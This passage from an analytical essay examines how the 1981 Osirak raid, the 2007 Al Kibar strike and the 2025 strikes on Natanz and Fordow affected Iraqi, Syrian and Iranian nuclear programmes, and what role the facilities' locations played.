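The 12 kg of fuel already in Iraq was a different danger, because Iraq could have tried to make a bomb from it without running the reactor. Albright assumes that an early Iraqi weapon would have needed about 15 kg, so this fuel was not quite enough. According to Shafaq News, the French had taken secret precautions, including irradiating fuel in advance, which makes it dangerous to handle and so harder to divert. The raid did not destroy the fuel, and nine years later Iraq planned to use it in a bomb.

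### The secret programme after the raid

Reiter's technical argument implies that the raid destroyed something of little military value. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists from the programme, to examine the raid's consequences. She describes Iraq's effort before the attack as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields). Iraq had no dedicated staff or budget for building a weapon.

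She finds that the raid had mixed effects. It triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The programme was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. She concludes that such attacks can increase the long-term risk that the target will acquire nuclear weapons.

She and Reiter disagree about how much the loss of the reactor mattered. Enriching uranium was harder than making plutonium in a reactor Iraq could use freely. But if Reiter is right that the French would have cut off the fuel, Iraq could not have used the reactor freely, and the raid closed a route that was already mostly blocked.

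Soon after the attack, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in detention since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility \*Began\* Weapons Program* quotes the physicist Richard Wilson as saying the release came in early July 1981, while Reiter dates Jafar's return to work to September. In Jafar's memoir, Saddam tells him that Iraq could not hold off the Israelis "without something to deter them with", and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret.

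By the end of 1981 Iraq had formally decided to enrich uranium. Jafar later told inspectors that the raid had been a good catalyst, and that Iraq could not have carried out the enrichment programme without it.

Iraq also became better at hiding its programme. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that leaving would expose Iraq's intentions. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while work on the bomb continued elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise industrial sites, mask their heat, and build walls that would blow outwards in an explosion, leaving the rest of the structure standing for quick repair.

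In June 1983, seventeen months after Iraq set up a special office for enrichment research, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in the country. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that bombing can drive a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

### How much did the programme grow?

Reiter writes that after the attack the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures come from Jafar's memoir and a 2003 CNN interview with Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist. *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (Scoblete, 2012) quotes another writer using the same figures in the debate over whether to bomb Iran.

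Hamza is a doubtful source. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who ran the weapons programme before defecting in 1995, called him a "professional liar". Albright once co-wrote an article with Hamza but came to believe that he was exaggerating his experiences.

The rough number of staff is better supported than the $10 billion figure. Albright cites CIA testimony from 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* (2004), the nuclear volume of the Duelfer Report, puts the programme at several thousand people in early 1991. Albright puts the cost of enrichment at more than $1 billion, which excludes weapon design but is still far below $10 billion.

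Most of the growth also came years after the raid. The enrichment office opened in January 1982 with at most several hundred people, most of them from the existing atomic energy commission. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq began to take serious steps towards a nuclear infrastructure only near the end of the war with Iran, in the late 1980s. The raid may explain why the programme started, but the approaching end of the war and Kamel's growing power probably had more influence on its later size.

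### What inspectors found after the Gulf War

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, UN and IAEA inspectors uncovered a programme far larger than outsiders had suspected. Iraq had worked on at least five enrichment methods. It was starting up EMIS machines at Tarmiya, which had so far yielded only micrograms of enriched uranium. It had also built a working centrifuge with help from German engineers, and had a first design for a bomb.

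Albright later estimated that, without the war, Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for its first weapon by 1995 and for almost 20 by the end of the century. He stresses how uncertain these figures are, since Iraq might have struggled to move from laboratory tests to mass production.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq ordered a crash programme to build one bomb within six months from the fuel of its French and Soviet research reactors. It had 39.5 kg of this uranium, enriched to about 84% on average, including the 12 kg that France had delivered before the Israeli raid. Several inspectors thought that Iraq might have finished a device by the end of 1991 if it had solved the remaining technical problems. Iraq's quickest route to a bomb therefore used fuel that the raid had left behind, although the project's scientists had gained much of their experience in the secret programme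 that followed the raid.

Secrecy protected part of the programme from the 1991 bombing. Coalition aircraft hit nearly all the key nuclear sites but missed the centrifuge research centre at Rashdiya and the planned centrifuge plant at Al Furat. MEMRI's *Former Iraqi Nuclear Agency Official Dr. Alaa Al-Tamimi* (2024) reports Al-Tamimi's view that the secret programme escaped because of a lack of intelligence.

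The Duelfer Report offers some support to both critics and defenders of the Osirak raid. It says that the raid, together with Iraq's failure to replace the reactor, "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program", and critics can point to this new secrecy. But the report also assesses that Saddam had been committed to getting a bomb since the 1970s and had sponsored the foreign-built facilities to support a weapons programme. On that reading, the raid changed how Saddam pursued a bomb he already wanted.

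### What Saddam wanted before 1981

Much of the dispute comes from conflating Iraq's will to build a bomb with its capability to do so. The raid could have damaged Iraq's capability while strengthening Saddam's will, though how much his will grew depends on how strong it already was.

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist writing on Arms Control Wonk, found the Iraqi scientists unanimous that Osirak was not part of a secret weapons programme and that the secret enrichment effort began in the days after the attack. Jafar gives the same account in his memoir, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it might be, because they all had reason to present the reactor as peaceful and blame Israel for what followed.

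Saddam's own statements are harder to reconcile with a peaceful programme. In September 1975 he publicly called the purchase of the French reactors the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. In March 1979 he told a private meeting of senior party officials that Iraq would get a bomb from "our Soviet friends" and use it to deter Israel's nuclear weapons, so that Iraq could fight a long conventional war to recover the land that Arab states had lost in 1967. *The Israel Factor and the Iraqi Nuclear Program* (2011) quotes the transcript, one of millions of Iraqi records captured during and after the 2003 invasion. Brands and Palkki conclude in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) that his interest in nuclear weapons was largely offensive.

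Reiter also reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. That would be strong evidence of a programme before the raid, but the claim comes from Hamza.

The Iraqi evidence shows that Saddam already wanted a bomb before the raid, but had not yet built a working weapons organisation by June 1981, when his best physicist was in detention. His scientists had been studying enrichment before the attack, but by Iraq's own account the decision to pursue it came afterwards. The evidence cannot show whether he would have ordered his scientists to divert plutonium once Osirak was running, or how long he would have waited before starting a secret programme if Israel had left the reactor alone.

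The strike killed few people, but it still hardened Iraq's resolve. Saddam reportedly complained to Jafar that Israel was allowed nuclear weapons when Iraq was not, and said that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. He could have said the same after a raid that killed nobody. Attacking a remote site might spare civilians and still leave the government just as determined to recover.

### One assumption that reverses the answer

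Whether the raid delayed or sped up Iraq's bomb programme depends heavily on Saddam's intentions. Albright projects that, after the raid, Iraq would have had enough uranium for its first bomb in 1995, about 14 years after choosing enrichment.

Suppose Israel had never attacked and Saddam had already decided to use Osirak for a bomb. If Iraq had begun making plutonium at the start of 1982, at the 2 kg a year its own scientists estimated, it would have had 5 kg by the middle of 1984. On these assumptions, the raid delayed Iraq by about ten and a half years, close to what Israel claimed.

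Suppose instead that Saddam had made no such decision. Without the raid, Iraq would have used the reactor for research and perhaps begun secret enrichment only in 1985. With the same 14 years of work, it would have had enough uranium in 1999. The raid would then have sped the programme up by four years.

| Iraq without the raid | First bomb's worth of material | Delay caused by the raid |
|---|---|---|
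| Saddam had already decided to use Osirak, and the diversion succeeded | mid-1984 | about +10.5 years |
| Saddam had already decided to use Osirak, but France cut off the fuel in 1983 and Iraq turned to enrichment | 1997 | −2 years |
| Saddam had not decided, and Iraq began enrichment in 1985 | 1999 | −4 years |

The dates 1983 and 1985 are only illustrations, and different dates would change the size of the effect. For example, if a determined Saddam had started secret enrichment in 1981 alongside the reactor, the raid would have made no difference to that route. The middle row matters most for judging the case for the raid, which needs more than proof of Saddam's intentions. Iraq would also have had to divert plutonium for more than two years without losing its fuel supply. Given what Reiter found about the inspections and the fuel, this is the least likely of the three cases. The raid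 more likely brought the secret programme forward than held Iraq back, though nobody can say by how long.

Even the first row overstates the delay, because Iraq also needed a weapon that worked. By 1991 its scientists had not yet mastered the explosive lenses that squeeze the core or the device that starts the chain reaction, and a plutonium bomb would have needed both too. If these problems had held Iraq up until 1992, the delay would shrink from ten and a half years to three. Iraq might have worked on the design sooner if it had had plutonium, but Reiter points out that it would have had far fewer people to do the work.

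*The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security research institute INSS, argues that later events delayed Iraq's programme for much longer than the technical damage alone would have. The Gulf War, which began because Saddam invaded Kuwait, stopped Iraq from getting a bomb. Pollack can credit the raid with keeping a nuclear weapon out of that war only if Osirak would have given Iraq one by January 1991. Fields thinks that without the invasion, the secret programme could well have enabled Iraq to build a bomb by the mid-to-late 1990s.

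## Why did Israel bomb Al Kibar in 2007, and why did Syria not respond?

Al Kibar was far more isolated than Osirak. The reactor stood in the desert of eastern Syria, about 800 metres from the Euphrates and a long way from the country's biggest cities. *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, a page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, puts it 10 km north of the town of At Tibnah. Israel bombed the reactor shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, when it was nearly ready to start. Syria did not retaliate, and Bashar al-Assad's government never admitted that it had lost a reactor.

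### How Israel found the reactor

Assad relied on secrecy to protect the project. His adviser General Mohammed Suleiman ran it outside the normal defence establishment and sent sensitive messages by motorcycle courier in wax-sealed envelopes. Even the army's chief of staff did not know about the reactor, according to Ynet's *Ex-CIA director*, an interview with Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA in 2007. Extra outer walls hid the shape of the building, which resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. A former director at Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre, cited in Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), recalled that staff who went to the site learned nothing beyond their own speciality.

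The remote location kept away people who might have talked, but satellites could still see the building. American image analysts noticed it in 2004 and labelled it "enigmatic" because they could not tell what it was for. That year the US National Security Agency intercepted messages from the area to North Korea, in a code that the CIA could not break. US officials had been gathering information on nuclear ties between Syria and North Korea since 2001, but Arms Control Today's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that they did not identify the building as a reactor until spring 2007.

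Israel learned that Al Kibar was a reactor from stolen photographs of its interior. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky 2012), a New Yorker article that draws on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, reports that Mossad agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, in early March 2007 while he was out. They copied roughly three dozen colour photographs from his computer, some of which showed North Korean workers. The engineering matched North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, a design that no other country had built in the previous 35 years. According to NTI, the Syrian reactor could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

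### Why Bush declined to attack

In April 2007 Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, took the photographs to Washington. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted the United States to bomb the reactor. President George W. Bush first told his intelligence chiefs to confirm the facts and keep them secret. The CIA compared the photographs with satellite images and asked a separate "red team" to argue that the building was something else. The team concluded that the building had to be either a reactor or a fake one.

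Bush's advisers then disagreed about what to do. Elliott Abrams, the deputy national security adviser, recalled that they gave Bush covert, military and diplomatic options (Keinon, *Abrams*). Vice President Dick Cheney wanted an American strike. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, proposed telling the IAEA about the reactor, demanding that Syria halt work and admit inspectors, and going to the UN Security Council if Syria refused. She feared that a strike would start a war with Syria and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Israel had fought the year before. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, joked that every administration gets one pre-emptive war against a Muslim country and that this one had already had its turn.

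The decisive meeting took place on 17 June. Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's account of what Hayden told the president. Hayden had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had been cooperating on one for ten years, medium confidence that North Korea had built it, and only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. The CIA had found no plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, no means of making the fuel, and no team working on a warhead.

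Hayden also told Bush that the CIA could think of no other use for the reactor. But "low confidence" made an American strike politically impossible, because the United States had invaded Iraq four years earlier based on false intelligence about its weapons. Bush wrote in his memoir that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program".

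Jeffrey Lewis, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk post, could not understand why anyone had found the missing plants reassuring, since the agencies might not have known where to look. His doubt proved sound when the IAEA reported in September 2026 that Syria had made the reactor's fuel at its own plant. The IAEA also linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities", meaning plutonium separation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

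Woodward's sources presented the U.S. decision not to strike as a lesson learned from Iraq, and Hayden reportedly shaped his briefing to discourage one. In *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011), Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, who all took part in the deliberations, reject Woodward's account as misleading.

Bush told Olmert on 13 July that he had chosen diplomacy. Olmert answered that Assad would use the talks to stall until the reactor was running, and that Israel would destroy it. Bush replied, "We will not get in your way," according to Doran's *Red Light, Green Light*, which takes the account from Yaakov Katz's book on the raid.

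Because the site was remote, few deaths were expected whether Israel or the United States bombed it, so low expected deaths cannot explain why Israel attacked and the United States declined. The recorded arguments in Washington were about the quality of the intelligence and the risk of a wider war. Israel had more to fear from a Syrian bomb, and it had publicly committed to the Begin Doctrine in 1981.

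### The river and the deadline

Amos Yadlin, who led Israeli military intelligence at the time, said in 2026 that it had estimated Israel had about two months before the reactor went into operation. As at Osirak, the risk of contamination meant that Israel had to strike before the reactor was running. Unlike at Osirak, the radioactive material would have threatened people far from the site, because bombing a running reactor could have contaminated the Euphrates, which flows on through Syria and into Iraq.

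Although Al Kibar was in the desert, it stood beside a river that people drank from downstream. Bombing the reactor after it started up could have contaminated their water, so Israel was under pressure to strike early, as it had been at Osirak because Baghdad was close. Other remote reactors may pose the same problem, since a large reactor needs a lot of cooling water and its builders have reason to put it beside a river even in empty country.

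Assad hoped Israel and the West would discover the project too late to attack it, according to The Jerusalem Post. Once the reactor was running, the danger that a strike would contaminate the river would have given it some protection.

Ehud Barak, who became Israel's defence minister in June, challenged the deadline. He told the security cabinet that a careful attack soon after start-up would not contaminate the Euphrates, which was plausible for a reactor that had barely run. Barak wanted the army to have more time to prepare for a Syrian counter-attack. Olmert suspected that Barak was also waiting for an official inquiry into the 2006 Lebanon war, due to report around the end of the year, which might force Olmert out and leave Barak to lead the operation. Barak has called such claims fabrications and says he always believed that Israel must destroy the reactor.

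After half a dozen meetings the cabinet sided with Olmert. Its members agreed that a strike might start a war, and Olmert and Barak wrote that possibility into the resolution by hand. The ministers disagreed about how long Israel could safely wait.

Israel also feared that Assad would learn it had found the reactor. He could then have moved anti-aircraft weapons to the site or, as Abrams suggested to Makovsky, put a kindergarten beside it. The expected death toll could therefore be relied on to stay low only while Syria did not know an attack was coming. The secret was getting harder to keep, and Doran writes that about 2,000 people knew of the reactor by the time of the strike.

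In early September an American journalist asked the Israeli embassy in Washington whether Israel knew that Syria was building a military reactor. A senior intelligence official told Ynet (*Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007*) that this question convinced the cabinet it had to act quickly. Ministers approved the strike on 5 September, with one abstention, and the aircraft took off that night.

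### A strike that Assad could deny

Israeli planners considered a broad air attack, a narrower one and a ground raid by special forces. They chose the narrower air attack because they thought Syria was less likely to retaliate if the operation attracted little attention. Assad had broken his obligations to the IAEA by not declaring the reactor, so he had a reason to keep quiet about losing it. Psychologists who had studied him for the Israeli army advised against cornering him with a public claim of success. Staying silent would leave him room to deny the attack, which Israeli officials called a "zone of denial".

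The reactor's remote location helped the plan. Makovsky reports that the Israelis expected a strike there to kill few or no civilians, and perhaps to escape public notice altogether. If the reactor had stood near Damascus, thousands of people would have heard the explosions, and Assad would have had to explain them. By contrast, a data centre's customers might notice its loss within minutes, wherever it stood.

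Four F-15s and four F-16s flew north along the Mediterranean coast and then east along the border between Syria and Turkey. Electronic jamming blinded Syria's air defences. Between 12.40 and 12.53 am the pilots radioed the code word "Arizona" to report that they had dropped their bombs, a total of 17 tons according to Makovsky and 24 tons according to Ynet. The Israelis say Syria fired no air-defence missiles. A satellite image the next morning showed the reactor split in half.

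Makovsky writes that the strike killed at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen, while Syria reported no casualties. No public inquiry has settled the number. If the upper figure is right, the strike killed about three times as many people as the Osirak raid, even though Al Kibar was much further from a city. Isolation protects bystanders but not the people inside the building. Israel had timed the Osirak raid in a way that spared some of the workers there.

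### Three explanations for Syria's restraint

The day after the strike, Syria's state news agency said that air defences had driven off Israeli aircraft, which had dropped munitions on deserted land and done no damage. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. He reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". His ambassador to the United Nations continued to deny that Israel had bombed anything.

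People inside Syria believed the official story. Andrew Tabler, a Syria specialist who was in Damascus at the time, told Makovsky that people there could not imagine that Assad had secretly built a reactor, let alone that Israel had destroyed one.

Israel and the United States worked to keep the strike quiet. Israeli officials briefed Egypt and Jordan and asked their leaders to make no public statements, and Olmert flew to Moscow to brief Vladimir Putin. Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role, but Rice persuaded Bush to honour Israel's request for silence. American officials later told The Washington Times (2008) that they had said nothing for seven months to avoid goading Syria into retaliation.

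Israel may also have offered Assad something close to a bargain. The Jerusalem Post's *An attack on a Syrian reactor*, an opinion article, recounts that Israel sent him a message through Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan. In it, Israel warned him not to build another reactor, asked him not to publicise the attack, and promised not to publicise it either.

All this fits the theory that deniability prevented a war. But Assad might have held back even if Israel had openly claimed the strike, either because Syria was too weak to fight or because he needed to hide his breach of the rules.

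Syria's weakness is not an obvious explanation for its restraint, because the CIA had expected that weakness to lead to war. The agency's analysts thought that Assad, humiliated when international pressure forced his troops out of Lebanon in 2005, could not risk looking weak again and would have to go to war. Dagan disagreed, pointing out that Assad had always preferred to avoid direct confrontation and that a war would reveal the reactor even to his Russian allies, who did not know about it. He predicted that Assad would hold back if Israel attacked covertly. Hayden later admitted that Dagan had been right.

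Dagan made this prediction before the strike, so it deserves more weight than an explanation devised afterwards. But he based it on Assad's caution and need for secrecy as well as on Israeli silence, and we cannot tell from its success which of the three mattered most.

On 24 April 2008 the US government publicly described the reactor, released photographs of it and confirmed that it had been destroyed. Few foreign governments could have taken Assad's denials seriously after that, yet he kept making them and still did not retaliate. This is some evidence that foreign silence was not the only thing restraining him, since the announcement should otherwise have put him under new pressure to respond. But by then seven months had passed, and anger may have faded. Assad had also begun indirect peace talks with Israel in February 2008, and a war would have ended them.

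Assad did not go to war over two killings in 2008 either. In February a car bomb killed the Hezbollah commander Imad Mughniyeh in Damascus, and in August Israeli naval commandos shot Suleiman dead at his seaside home. American diplomats reported that Suleiman's death divided Syria's leaders, some of whom wanted to abandon the talks with Israel. No one has shown that Mughniyeh's killing was connected with the reactor, so Assad's restraint after it suggests a general reluctance to fight. Israel did not claim responsibility for either killing at the time, so Assad could again avoid blaming it.

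Syria probably did not respond because Assad did not want a war and Israel's silence made it easy for him to avoid one. He had broken the rules himself, which gave him a lasting reason to keep quiet too. The low civilian death toll may also have helped, mainly because it left him little to explain. A target with nothing to hide would have had less reason to keep quiet. The Daily Beast made this point in 2012, when it argued that striking and then staying silent could not work against Iran, whose programme was already public knowledge.

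### The muted reaction abroad

Foreign governments said much less about the strike than they had about Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak. The Security Council had condemned that raid, but it passed no resolution condemning this one. When Olmert phoned Bush after the strike, Bush told him he could count on America's support if Syria responded.

The small number of bystanders probably had little to do with this, since the Osirak raid had also killed few people. But Begin had announced that raid, whereas in 2007 neither Israel nor Syria would say what had happened. For months, outsiders disagreed about what Israel had hit. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, was among those who doubted that the building had been a reactor. Some states did object, including Iran, which has condemned the attack for more than a decade, according to *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026).

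### What the inspectors found

Syria quickly cleared the ruins, bulldozed much of a nearby hill over the remains, and put up a new building on top. After refusing several requests, Syria let IAEA inspectors visit for a single day in June 2008. They found particles of processed natural uranium, which Syria attributed to Israeli munitions. The IAEA judged this unlikely because of the particles' composition. It also found traces of graphite, which this type of reactor uses to slow neutrons.

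On 24 May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, which Syria should have declared. Its board found Syria in breach of its obligations and referred the matter to the Security Council. Israel officially admitted the strike only in March 2018.

The inquiry made little progress until Assad fell in December 2024. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the new government wrote to the agency on 17 July 2026 about a store of nuclear material it had discovered. Inspectors then visited the store and returned to Al Kibar, where an excavation had exposed part of the reactor's cooling system.

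The IAEA's report confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). Inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at the storage site, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods. Western analysts had long suspected that Syria was hiding about 50 tonnes.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, described the reactor as "almost completed" and very efficient at making material for weapons, but said that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). The board closed the investigation unanimously on 9 September, though Britain's representative noted that the origin of the uranium still needed explaining (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). The IAEA also has not established when Syria made the fuel rods. If they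 were ready by September 2007, Syria could have loaded the reactor within weeks. If Syria made some of them later, Assad had not given up when Israel destroyed the building.

### Did the strike end Syria's programme?

The strike's long-term effect is hard to judge because Syria's civil war would have disrupted any nuclear project from 2011 onwards. The most informative period is the three and a half years between the strike and the war, when Assad was firmly in power. No evidence has emerged that he started another reactor in those years. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the strike mostly destroyed the programme and that the remaining sites were largely inactive.

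Without the strike, if the reactor had started at the end of 2007 and produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, it would have made enough for three to six by early 2011. That is an upper limit, since new reactors often run poorly at first. Syria also could not have used the plutonium in weapons until it had separated it from the used fuel, and the IAEA has reported only plans for that step. Even so, the strike probably kept Syria from having a large stock of plutonium when the civil war began.

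Al Kibar is a clearer case of delay than Osirak because the Syrian reactor was well suited to making plutonium and no inspectors knew it existed.

Iraq had turned to secret enrichment within months of losing its reactor, but Assad is not known to have done anything similar. Syria depended on North Korea for the most important part of the expertise and design, according to another former director whom Al Majalla cites, so it may have been unable to continue alone. Inspectors were asking for access to its other sites, and Suleiman, who had managed the project, was dead within eleven months of the strike. Assad's denials may also have constrained him, since he could not openly demand a replacement for a reactor that he said had never existed.

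Some evidence suggests that Assad kept open the option of trying again. US officials said in April 2008 that they had information about continued North Korean help after the strike, and Syria kept its uranium for the rest of his rule. He may have kept it for another attempt, or because getting rid of it would have risked exposure. The civil war then made his intentions largely irrelevant. It also brought new dangers, because Islamic State fighters controlled the area from 2015 to 2017. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) credits Israel with ensuring that extremists could not capture a reactor there.

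The strike probably halted the programme for as long as Assad was strong enough to run one, and the civil war then kept him from reviving it. If Syria had stayed at peace, the strike might only have delayed the programme.

The uranium remained in Syria after Israel destroyed the reactor. According to Axios, soon after Assad's fall Israel bombed the entrances to "Site 99", where his government had stored nuclear material from the Al Kibar project, and later threatened to bomb the site again. The United States instead brokered an agreement that brought in the IAEA. The agency now has the uranium under surveillance, and Syria has said the material will stay in the country.

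## What part did location play in the 2025 strikes on Natanz and Fordow?

Israel bombed the Osirak and Al Kibar reactors before either had started. It could not do the same at Natanz and Fordow, because Iran had been enriching uranium there for years by June 2025. But these were centrifuge plants, so bombing them during operation was much less dangerous for people nearby than bombing a running reactor.

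Both plants were outside cities, but the halls at Natanz were fairly close to the surface, while those at Fordow were deep inside a mountain. Comparing the two can therefore separate the effect of burial from that of distance from cities.

### The two plants

Natanz, Iran's biggest enrichment site, is around 140 miles south of Tehran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets*. *The Ayatollah's Nuclear Gamble*, a 2012 study on the Wilson Center's website, says that few people live in the surrounding countryside and that the wind does not usually blow towards the cities of Natanz or Kashan. Iran put the main centrifuge halls beneath reinforced concrete and about 22 metres of earth, but kept part of a smaller pilot plant above ground.

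The area around Fordow was less empty. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) places the plant about 20 km north of Qom, a holy city of more than a million people. Osirak was roughly as far from Baghdad. Yet *The Fallout Factor in Targeting Iran’s Nuclear Program*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, refers to Fordow's "isolated location" and lists it among the reasons why a strike would spread little contamination. A similar distance had not removed the fear of fallout at Osirak, and it was enough at Fordow mainly because the plant had no reactor.

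Iran chose a mountain site for Fordow to protect the plant from bombs. In a letter to the IAEA in October 2009, it explained that foreign governments had threatened to attack Natanz, and that it wanted a second plant "so that the enrichment activities shall not be suspended" if they did. The letter does not mention the safety of people in Qom. Iran also kept Fordow secret until September 2009, when it told the IAEA about the plant. By its own account, it had begun construction in the second half of 2007, and the agency found the delay in reporting inconsistent with Iran's obligations.

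| | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Sparsely populated countryside | Mountain about 20 km from Qom |
| Cover over the main halls | About 22 m of earth, plus concrete | About 80–90 m of rock |
| First serious damage | 13 June, by Israel | 22 June, by the United States |
| Heaviest US bombs dropped | 2 | 12 |

### What a hit could release

The main danger at both plants was chemical, from uranium hexafluoride gas. A few days before the American attack, Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, explained in Michigan Public's *If a U.S. 'bunker buster' hits a nuclear site* (2025) that the gas was unlikely to travel far because its molecules are so heavy. A radiation expert told the German broadcaster DW that any contamination would probably be local, though wind might carry some of it to neighbouring countries.

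The 2012 study had rated the chemical danger far higher. It estimated that toxic clouds from Natanz could kill or injure between 800 and 7,000 people in the surrounding countryside. It left out Fordow for lack of information.

Its worst forecast was for Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium into hexafluoride a few miles from a large city. If 5% to 20% of a 371-tonne stock escaped into the air, the cloud could reach districts with 240,000 to 352,000 residents. The study assumed that 5% to 20% of these residents would be harmed, or roughly 12,000 to 70,000 casualties. In Deseret News (2024), a co-author put the total for four sites, including the Bushehr power reactor, at 5,000 to 85,000.

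Israel and the United States both bombed Isfahan anyway. Either their planners expected much less harm than the study predicted, or they accepted the risk. The Pentagon prepares casualty estimates for such strikes but does not usually publish them, so outsiders cannot tell which. The attacks show that being near a city was not enough to protect a site whose main hazard was chemical.

### The bomb needed for Fordow

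Israel could bomb Natanz by itself, but it had no good way to reach the halls at Fordow. BusinessGhana's *Iran's secretive nuclear site* reports that Israel's bunker-busting bombs work to a depth of less than 10 metres, while Fordow's tunnels were thought to be 80 to 90 metres down. The only conventional Western bomb thought capable of reaching them was the American GBU-57, which weighs 30,000 pounds and can pass through about 61 metres of earth before it explodes. DW notes that it is too heavy for Israel's aircraft.

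If these figures are right, even the GBU-57 could not reach the tunnels with a single hit. The attackers would have to drop several bombs on the same spot, so that each went deeper than the last. The Americans had prepared for this for 15 years, with hundreds of test shots, according to the U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*.

Burial seems to have increased the force needed to attack Fordow. The United States dropped 360,000 pounds of bombs on it, about eleven times as much as Israel used on Osirak in 1981, and sent more than 125 aircraft on the whole operation, compared with Israel's 14.

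Burying Fordow made it much harder to attack but had much less effect on the number of civilians at risk. It probably reduced that number, since the rock would also contain gas released inside. Fordow would therefore have been an acceptable target for a planner worried about civilian deaths, but nearly impossible to attack without heavy bombers.

Iran was also digging newer tunnels in a mountain close to Natanz. Before the war, The War Zone's *Iranian Underground Nuclear Facility May Be A Hard Target* reported that satellite images suggested these might be too deep even for the GBU-57. Images taken after the June strikes showed no damage there. The tunnels are in the same empty area as the Natanz plant, which Israel and the United States bombed repeatedly, so distance from people cannot explain why only the plant was damaged. Depth may explain it, although the tunnels were also unfinished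 and so less urgent to destroy.

### From 13 June to the ceasefire

Israel attacked at about 3 am on 13 June 2025. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Strikes Iran* reports that about 200 aircraft used more than 330 munitions against over 100 targets in the opening assault. Israel first bombed the headquarters of the general staff and the intelligence services in Tehran, then attacked nuclear and missile sites.

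At Natanz, Israel destroyed an electrical substation, the main power building, the backup generators and the above-ground part of the pilot plant. It also attacked the main underground hall with ground-penetrating weapons. A week later, Grossi told the Security Council that the agency knew of no damage at Fordow (Grossi, 2025, *IAEA Director General Grossi’s Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*). Iran had built Fordow so that it could keep enriching if Natanz was bombed, and the plan worked for nine days.

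Fordow's location also gave Israel a reason to seek help from a stronger military. Israel's ambassador in Washington said publicly that the operation had to end with Fordow's elimination, and Israeli officials reportedly asked the United States for the bombs and aircraft that Israel lacked. On 19 June President Donald Trump said he would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack.

He took about two days. Seven B-2 bombers flew east from the United States for 18 hours, while others flew over the Pacific as decoys. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the raid at a Pentagon briefing, published by Iran Watch as *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). The lead bomber dropped two GBU-57s on Fordow at 2.10 am Iranian time on 22 June, and the others followed. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan.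 The strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan took 25 minutes, and Caine knew of no shots fired at the American aircraft.

Israel's earlier attacks had made it easier for the bombers to reach the sites. Trump had boasted on 17 June of "complete and total control of the skies over Iran", and Caine acknowledged that the bombers had used routes Israel had helped to open. An attacker without that help would have had to fight its way to Fordow.

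Another strike on 23 June hit Fordow's access roads and one of its entrances. That evening Trump announced a ceasefire, and the fighting stopped on 24 June after a last exchange of fire. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in twelve days Israel and the United States had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

### The radiation readings

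Nobody detected a dangerous release outside the plants. Before the American strikes, Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said radiation around Natanz was still normal, although bombs had probably scattered uranium compounds and hydrogen fluoride inside the plant. He considered chemical poisoning a greater danger than radiation, but workers could protect themselves with breathing equipment.

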